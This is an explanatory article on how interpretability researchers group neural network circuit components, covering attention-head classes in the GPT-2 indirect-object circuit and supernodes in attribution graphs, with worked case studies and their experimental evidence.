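# Grouping the parts of neural network circuits into modules, supernodes and higher-level variables

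## What is a circuit graph, and why are its parts grouped?

A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, and it computes each one using billions of numbers. The model learns this computation during training, rather than following steps that a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the computation does, step by step. Much of this research studies circuits. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that accounts for a given behaviour, and researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components of the network and whose edges are the effects those components have on each other.

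These graphs are usually too big to read, so researchers replace many parts of a circuit with fewer, larger units and describe the computation in terms of those units. The general name for this is coarse-graining. Which parts can be merged depends on what the nodes are.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position then has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after layer *i* as the sum of the stream after layer *i* − 1 and the outputs of layer *i*'s attention and MLP blocks. Because layers only add to the stream, a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20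 directly, without going through components in the layers between.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much the current position takes from each earlier one, and copies information in those proportions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works within one position. It computes a long list of numbers from the residual stream, one per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back into the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

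### From neurons to features

Using neurons as the nodes of a circuit graph is a problem because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Sparse dictionary learning is an attempt to undo the mixing. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software library of that name, gives the general form. A small auxiliary network takes a list of activations *h*, computes *z* = *f*(*Wh* + *b*), and approximates some target activations as *Vz* + *c*. Training determines *W*, *V*, *b* and *c*, and *f* never returns a negative value. Each entry of *z* is a feature. There are far more features than entries in *h*, often 32 times as many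 or more, and training pushes almost all of them to zero on any given input. A feature that is active on few inputs is more likely to represent one thing. To identify it, researchers look at the passages on which the feature is most active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

If the auxiliary network is trained to reproduce its input activations, it is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and its features describe the model's state at one place. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it approximates a piece of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 30 million features, of which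 an average of 235 were active per token.

The case against using neurons as the parts of a circuit graph is weaker than it was when this work began. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on four subject-verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, after it has combined its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance, roughly 200 neurons were enough to account for the behaviour almost perfectly, about as few as with SAE features. The test sentences come from simple grammatical templates, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. But it means the parts of a circuit graph need not be features. Grouping is still needed, because 200 neurons are far too many to hold in mind.

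### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

The attribution graph, a circuit graph that covers a single prompt and the output that follows it, has made grouping a pressing problem. Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP blocks replaced by the transcoder's predictions. On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model, it matched the original's top next token in 50% of test cases. The test set left out tokens that the original got wrong or could predict very easily.

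They then make the copy exact for the one prompt under study. At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP block's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to normalise its activations, at their values on this prompt. The result is called the local replacement model, and it produces the same outputs as the original model on this prompt.

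Freezing has a second purpose. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the strength of an edge is a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

A source feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to its target gives an edge of 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each earlier node contributes. The activation function then determines whether that input is large enough for the feature to be active. There are four types of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the logits of likely outputs, and error nodes, which hold the differences added back in the previous step.

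Both corrections have drawbacks. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Freezing attention means the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The graph contains edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". These edges are correct but almost useless, because the interesting part is how the model came to attend to the earlier name, which happened in the attention patterns.

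The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix *A*. The entries of *A* measure influence over one step, those of *A*² over two steps, and so on. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … therefore measures influence along all paths. The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output logits and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total, then prune the edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

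A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and practitioners estimate that annotating one takes a researcher an hour or two. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. They estimated that it gave satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite them for the same range, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) quotes a podcast's estimate of about two hours per prompt for someone experienced. None of these times seem to have been measured, but they agree, and at that rate a study of a thousand prompts would take one person most of a year.

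### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The local replacement model is built to give the same output as the original on its prompt, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Researchers get evidence from interventions, in which they change an activation inside the original model and observe the effect. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) lists the three common interventions.

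Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the behaviour persists, either the component was not needed or something else compensated for its removal.

Steering multiplies an activation by a factor, which can be negative. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully. They attributed this to their features capturing only part of the mechanism.

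Patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run, such as one on a slightly different prompt. This tests both whether the component matters and what information it carries.

All three work on a single feature or head, and equally on a whole group at once.

### The Dallas prompt

A recurring example in this literature is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

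Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built the attribution graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and read the features one by one. Some were active on Dallas, some on Texas, and some on the word "capital". Others were easier to describe by the outputs whose logits they raised, either capital cities in general or "Austin" in particular. The convention is to label these output features "say a capital" and "say Austin". These labels made the graph readable. Dallas features excite Texas features, "capital" features excite "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin that skip the Texas step. Intervening on the groups confirmed the main effects.

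Each label in that account covers several nodes. Hanna and colleagues annotated a graph for the same question in Google's much smaller Gemma-2 2B. Their "Texas" unit contains six features, spread from layer 4 to layer 20 and all at the token "Dallas", and their "capital" unit contains five. Patel and colleagues, who also used Gemma-2 2B, pruned their Dallas graph heavily and still had 42 features left. With a looser setting on other prompts, they had about 585.

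A model can have six features for Texas partly because the dictionary divides concepts more finely than the question requires. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active on text about the state's law and government, but only the Texas part matters for the Dallas prompt. In a small test of how fine these divisions are, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be, but found none.

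Parts are also grouped because many of them repeat the same information. Models tend to strengthen the same information layer after layer, so a transcoder that covers one layer at a time produces a chain of nearly identical features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Some of the grouping can therefore happen when researchers choose a transcoder, before they build the graph. The same feature may also be active at several neighbouring tokens, in which case it appears in the graph as several nodes with nearly the same edges.

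### Pruning and merging

Pruning and merging both make a graph smaller. Pruning removes parts and leaves a graph of the same kind with fewer nodes, each still a single feature. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for describing attribution graphs, defines a circuit in this way, as a subgraph that leaves out computation irrelevant to the output. It adds that much work remains after someone has found and verified a circuit, because the role of each node is still unknown. Merging, which treats several parts as one unit and keeps their joint effect, is part of that later work.

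Suppose three Texas features have edges of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to one "say Austin" feature. Pruning the weakest leaves two nodes and a total effect of 3.5. Merging all three leaves one node and the full effect of 4, but the reader can no longer tell how much each feature contributed. This is harmless if the three are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, but not if, for example, one of them also affects something else in the graph or has the opposite effect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a late feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" *less* likely in places where it is the probable next word. Someone sorting features by topic would group it with the "say Austin" features, even though it works against them.

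Pruning and merging can go wrong in different ways. Pruning may discard nodes that had a lot of influence, but the graph can be used to calculate how much was lost. Merging assumes that the members of a group are alike in the respect that matters, which the graph doesn't measure. Ameisen and colleagues measured what their pruning removed and left readers to judge whether their groups were sensible. Published diagrams usually combine pruning and merging, and also leave out nodes that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

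Researchers group other parts of a network besides the features in an attribution graph. The oldest circuit studies in language models sorted attention heads into functional classes, which are sets of heads said to do the same job in a circuit. A supernode is a set of nodes in an attribution graph, such as the six Texas features, that a researcher treats as one unit because they play a similar role on the prompt. A module is a set of components that interact or act together more strongly with each other than with the rest of the network, and it need not be tied to a particular prompt or behaviour. To define a high-level variable, a researcher starts with the task instead of the components. They write down a simple causal model of the task, with a variable for "state" that can be Texas or California, and then claim that this variable summarises what many components of the network are doing.

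## How have attention heads been sorted into functional classes by hand?

The standard example of sorting attention heads into functional classes by hand comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new circuit methods on this task.

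Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They sort these heads into the seven classes listed in the table. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

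| Class | Number | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also shows that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
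| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

### The evidence for each class

The researchers worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, which isolates the direct effect of one head on a chosen receiver. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy that used three unrelated names and so had no right answer. Then they reran the original, replaced one head's output with its value from the copy, and held every other head at its original output, so the change could reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. In a final run, they set the receiver to the value it had taken in the patched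 run, let everything after it respond, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 with the output logits as the receiver caused a large drop. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" from the final "to", with an average weight of 0.59. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each one attending fully to a single name. That name was among the head's top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head.

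Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These two heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". A head determines where to attend by comparing two lists of numbers, a query computed at the current position and a key at each earlier position. It then copies a third list, the value, from the positions it attends to. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four are called S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention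 to the subject (S).

S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The researchers separated these by patching in outputs from sentences with other names or with the names in swapped positions. If each signal counts as +1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and a random name counts as 0, then

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

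The position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model's output favored "John" over "Mary" by about as much as it had favored "Mary" before.

Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads led to four earlier heads, all acting at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", so they were classed as duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. Induction heads, already known from earlier work, attend from the second A in a sequence A B … A to B, which helps the model repeat the sequence. They need an earlier head to have recorded at B that A came before it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" revealed two heads that do this, called previous-token heads.

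The researchers then ran repeated sequences of random tokens through the model. The two previous-token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other head did, and the four duplicate-token and induction heads ranked near the top on tests of the behaviors they are named for. This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the IOI sentences, but it covers only the clear members. Wang and colleagues also added three heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) to the duplicate-token and induction classes as "fuzzy" members.

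The researchers did not expect to find the backup class. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name. They kept as backups the eight that were not already in another class and whose effect was above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

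Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference, and *F*(*C*) is the circuit's, which they measure by knocking out every head outside the circuit.

Faithfulness requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short, reaching 87% of the model's 3.56. This test is easy to pass, since a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came closer, within 0.1 of the full model.

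Completeness requires that removing any set *K* of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the model leaves the two with similar logit differences. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tested randomly chosen sets, each whole class of heads, and sets found by a step-by-step search for a large gap between the two logit differences.

Removing a whole class tests whether a circuit is missing backup heads. If *K* is the name movers, the model still does the task using its backup heads, so a complete circuit should too. The 13-head circuit failed this test. The 26-head circuit passed it, and also passed when *K* was a random set. But the search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed classes, and one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit is therefore a good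 guide to the effect of removing a whole class, but can be a very bad guide to the effect of removing heads from several classes.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in some situation. Removing a single head often changes little, because other heads in its class perform the same function. So the researchers tested most heads after knocking out the rest of the class. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, and restoring only head 7.3 raised it to 0.43. Every head in the circuit passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference, and two of the backup heads barely exceeded it.

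The researchers also used the classes to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

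None of the seven classes contains an MLP. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The model depends on them for the task, but the circuit leaves their role unexplained.

### Do the members of a class behave alike?

The eight backup heads don't all behave alike. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". All eight have a larger effect when researchers remove the name movers, but this only shows how they respond to that experiment, and it's unclear whether they have a common job in the undamaged model.

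The negative name movers are a more convincing class, but their name is too narrow. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words that have just appeared. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

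Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of test sentences. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. On this account, 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are predicting a word that has already appeared, and it would do the same to a word that isn't a name.

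Copy suppression also accounts for some of the backup behaviour. Without the name movers, the model predicts the right answer, "Mary", less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on IOI to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and ran them on ordinary text. Later parts of the models often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied a lot from token to token, and occasionally the prediction improved. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which is not a backup component. Removing a head tends to shrink the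 residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and what remains has a larger effect on the logits.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Self-repair can mislead researchers who sort heads by knocking them out, because it can make an important head look unimportant.

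Sorting also assumes that each head has one role, but a head can have more than one. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a small model that predicts the names of a function's arguments when they recur in its documentation. One of the model's heads behaves like a previous-token head in one part of the prompt and like an induction head in another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that ablating such a head disrupts several roles at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does.

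A single job can also be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), researchers trained a dictionary of smaller attention units to replace a model's heads, and about a quarter of the units drew on more than one head. If those units are the model's real parts, then sorting heads into classes means grouping mixtures of parts.

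### Which classes recur in other circuits?

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Their circuit has seven attention heads, which pass on the start year, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which raise the logits of later years. The circuit recovers 89.5% of the model's performance.

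Two of the seven heads are 5.5 and 6.9, the clear induction heads of the IOI circuit. Their presence makes sense because the prompt contains "17" followed by "32" and then "17" again. The name movers and S-inhibition heads are absent. MLPs, which the IOI account leaves out, perform the final step.

A task that also requires choosing among words in the prompt shares much more with IOI. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied such a task in the larger GPT-2 Medium. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They first found the IOI circuit in this model too, with different heads in the same roles. When they compared the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

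The tasks share most of their duplicate-token, induction and mover heads. They differ mainly in the middle of the circuit, where "content gatherer" heads direct the movers towards the object in the question on the colour task, while inhibition heads direct them away from the repeated name on IOI. The inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help. The model always answers with one of the three colours, but is right only 49.6% of the time.

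Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The movers also attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts. This is stronger evidence for the classes than the overlap in heads, because the researchers used a description from one task to repair the model's behaviour on another.

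However, the same study found that only three of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's greater-than circuit are also in its IOI circuit. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium lowers the repeated name's logit and so helps on IOI, while those in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit. The overlap in individual heads also shrinks in bigger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the IOI and colour tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also act as movers on the colour task, so a function seems to carry over between tasks more reliably than the particular heads that perform it.

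### Confirmations and revisions since 2024

Analyses that use features instead of whole heads have mostly confirmed the IOI classes. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, recovered name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and previous-token roles in GPT-2 small, though a few of the heads differ from the original list. They also found that the circuit uses different features depending on which name comes first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found this dependence on name order. They report that name mover 9.9 picks out the answer from different incoming signals in the two cases, so a class can have a stable output while its members rely on different inputs.

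Work on automatic circuit discovery suggests that the S-inhibition heads are easier to recognise as a group than one by one. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast method for scoring individual connections misses some of these heads because each has a low score. A slower search over a larger set of candidates kept all four.

The number of classes reflects the model, GPT-2 small, as well as the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a one-layer model only on a symbolic version of IOI. The model solved the task perfectly with two heads, one that adds up evidence for the names and one that suppresses the wrong name. GPT-2 small had to learn the task alongside everything else in its training data, which may be why its solution is spread across many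 more heads.

A more serious challenge is that Wang and colleagues kept all the connections between heads when they tested their circuit, so the 87% is better evidence for the list of heads than for the connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice can matter on a copying task in Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those the discovery method had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Repeated searches also returned different circuits that do the same computation, so the 26 heads may be one of several lists that would pass the same tests.

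The IOI circuit is so well known that it is a poor test for automated methods, because an AI agent that sorts its heads into the familiar classes may only be repeating what it has read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory. The answer names the main classes correctly, but it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the logit of "John", when they change where the name movers attend.

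## How do researchers group features into supernodes by hand?

The features in a supernode only need to play the same role on one prompt, whereas researchers expect a class of attention heads to do the same job across thousands of sentences. The standard method comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who group features that share an aspect relevant to the prompt. In their graph for an organisation's acronym, three features are active on the word "Digital". The features respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but these differences don't matter here because the acronym only needs the word's first letter. All three also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit. On another prompt, the same three features might belong in separate groups.

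### What makes features belong together

Before grouping features, researchers label them one by one. Features in the middle layers are the hardest to label from example texts and output tokens, so researchers also look at what those features connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by software but found human labels more reliable.

Researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. Which similarity they use depends on the claim they want to make. For example, they would group features by context to show that a model recognises the word "Digital", but by effect on the output to show that it is preparing to write a D.

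Ideally, the members of a supernode also excite each other and push later nodes in the same direction. If they push in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel when a researcher steers the whole group. Arora and colleagues often observed features with similar inputs and opposing effects on the output. Researchers also have to check the direction separately for each later node, because a single feature can promote one output and suppress another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku evaluates (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards "9" and also feed the computation that leads to "27".

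Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors (the lists of numbers that determine what each feature writes into the model) and by the adjacency matrix (the table of all the edges in the graph). No automatic method covered the full range of groups they needed. This is likely because each method measures one kind of similarity, while a person switches between several kinds within a single graph.

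In the interface that Hanna and colleagues built into their public library, users pin the nodes they find important, group similar ones into supernodes and label each supernode. The page's URL stores these groups, so users can extract them and intervene on them. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes the usual routine as inspecting features across many examples, grouping them by intuition and refining the groups by trial and error.

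Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2 2B. On average, the annotators had put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups, or about five per group. With the pruning that Patel and colleagues used for their comparison, such graphs have roughly 585 features, so the hand-made groups cover only about 6% of them, and a supernode diagram leaves out the rest.

### Edges between supernodes

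Once the groups exist, the software has to turn many edges between features into one edge between groups. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average over the members *t* of the receiving group:

edge from *S* to *T* = Σ *e*(*t*) × *a*(*t*) ÷ Σ *e*(*t*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the combined edge from all members of *S* to *t*, rescaled by *t*'s total input, and *e*(*t*) is the fraction of *t*'s input that comes from outside its own group.

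Suppose *T* has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 0.4 from *S*. The second mostly amplifies the first, so only a quarter of its input comes from outside, including 0.1 from *S*. The edge from *S* to *T* is (1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1) ÷ 1.25 = 0.34, whereas a plain average would give 0.25. The weighting reduces the influence of members that mainly repeat what others in the group have computed. Without it, a long chain of near-identical features would make the group's outside inputs look weak.

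### How researchers test the groups

To test a group, researchers change all its members at once and look at the effect on other groups and on the output. In the case studies below, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group by setting each member's activation to the negative of its original value. They kept the attention patterns fixed, as they had when building the graph.

Because this setup holds attention fixed, suppressing a group will nearly always affect the groups it feeds directly. Effects further along the path are more informative, especially the change in the model's output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. This matters because a researcher who could regroup features afterwards could make almost any diagram fit the results.

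### The acronym DAG

The first case study uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". An 18-layer research model gives the completion "DAG" a probability of 99%. The supernode graph has a path for each letter. The "Digital" group excites features for writing D first, the "Analytics" group those for writing A second, and the "Group" group those for writing G third. These features feed into "say DA" and "say DAG" groups. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

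Suppressing the "Group" features reduced the probability of "DAG" to 1%. The figures in *Circuit Tracing* show that "ADA" became the most likely output at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The loss of the G matches the diagram's prediction, but "ADA" fits it poorly because the D and A paths were left alone, so the output should have started with "DA".

One member of the "say DA" group probably explains the discrepancy. It raises the logit of "ada" most, ahead of "da", "dam" and "dag". The group's label fairly summarizes its role on the original prompt, but leaves out a detail that became decisive once the researchers removed the G.

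The experiment also showed that suppressing groups equally doesn't make them comparable. Suppressing the group for writing A second hardly changed the output at the standard strength, and Ameisen and colleagues had to use five times that strength to see an effect. This group acts on the output mostly through the "say DA" group. It also contains only one feature, while the group for writing D first contains six. A group can look unimportant because the researcher put few features into it.

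The graph also shows that the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and later, so suppressing them should work best when the researchers stop intervening before layer 13. Intervening in the later layers too would hold those layers' MLP outputs at precomputed values, and the suppression couldn't spread through them. The results matched this prediction, although the researchers suppressed the features at ten times the standard strength.

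### Michael Jordan and basketball

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the same 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. One path in the supernode graph runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to a "say a sport" group, which raises the logits of sports in general. The other runs from a "Michael Jordan and celebrities" group to a "basketball discussion" group, which favours basketball over football.

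Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" group and the "Michael Jordan" group separately. Each suppression had a large effect on the output and a comparatively small effect on the other group, which supports the claim that the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" group also had a large effect on the output, as expected if that group is an intermediate step toward the answer.

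The "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature for the two words together, features for "Michael" or "Jordan" alone, and features for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic features, such as one that responds to both Jordan and the Old West and another that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The researchers included these because only their response to Jordan matters on this prompt. That is reasonable for explaining one output, but the group's name does not describe what its features respond to in general.

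*Circuit Tracing* is also loose in applying the rule about matching effects. In its published interactive graph, one late member of the "basketball discussion" group receives a strong positive edge from an earlier member (0.201) but weak negative edges from three others (−0.007 to −0.022). Its direct edge to "basketball" is slightly negative (−0.012), but it still favours "basketball" over "football" because its edge to "football" is more negative (−0.045). The "say a sport" group also contains a feature labelled "don't say a popular sport". The suppression experiments support the parallel paths at the level of whole groups, but a reader who saw only the simplified diagram would assume far more agreement within each group than there is.

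### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the patterns were clearer. Unlike ordinary text, arithmetic let them plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot shows which of these sums the feature responds to, so they didn't have to guess from a handful of examples.

One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 excite a "lookup" group, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup group excites features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer at low or moderate precision. For example, one goes from "about 36 plus about 60" to "about 92". The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95.

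The lookup features need their own group because a feature can't detect every way of making a sum in one step. Its input is one contribution from each number, added together. If a feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also activate for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So there must be an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum.

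Suppressing either of the last-digit groups at the input weakened the entire last-digit path and left the size path, including "about 92", mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size groups did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two calculations are largely separate.

The experiment supports the view that the paths are separate, but it doesn't establish how the model picks a digit when one input is missing. With the "ends in 6" group suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues reported the mismatch and warned against reading much into such number patterns.

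A swap is a stricter test than suppression, because the researcher has to predict a specific new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations, where adding a volume number to a year gives the year of publication. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as the diagram implies.

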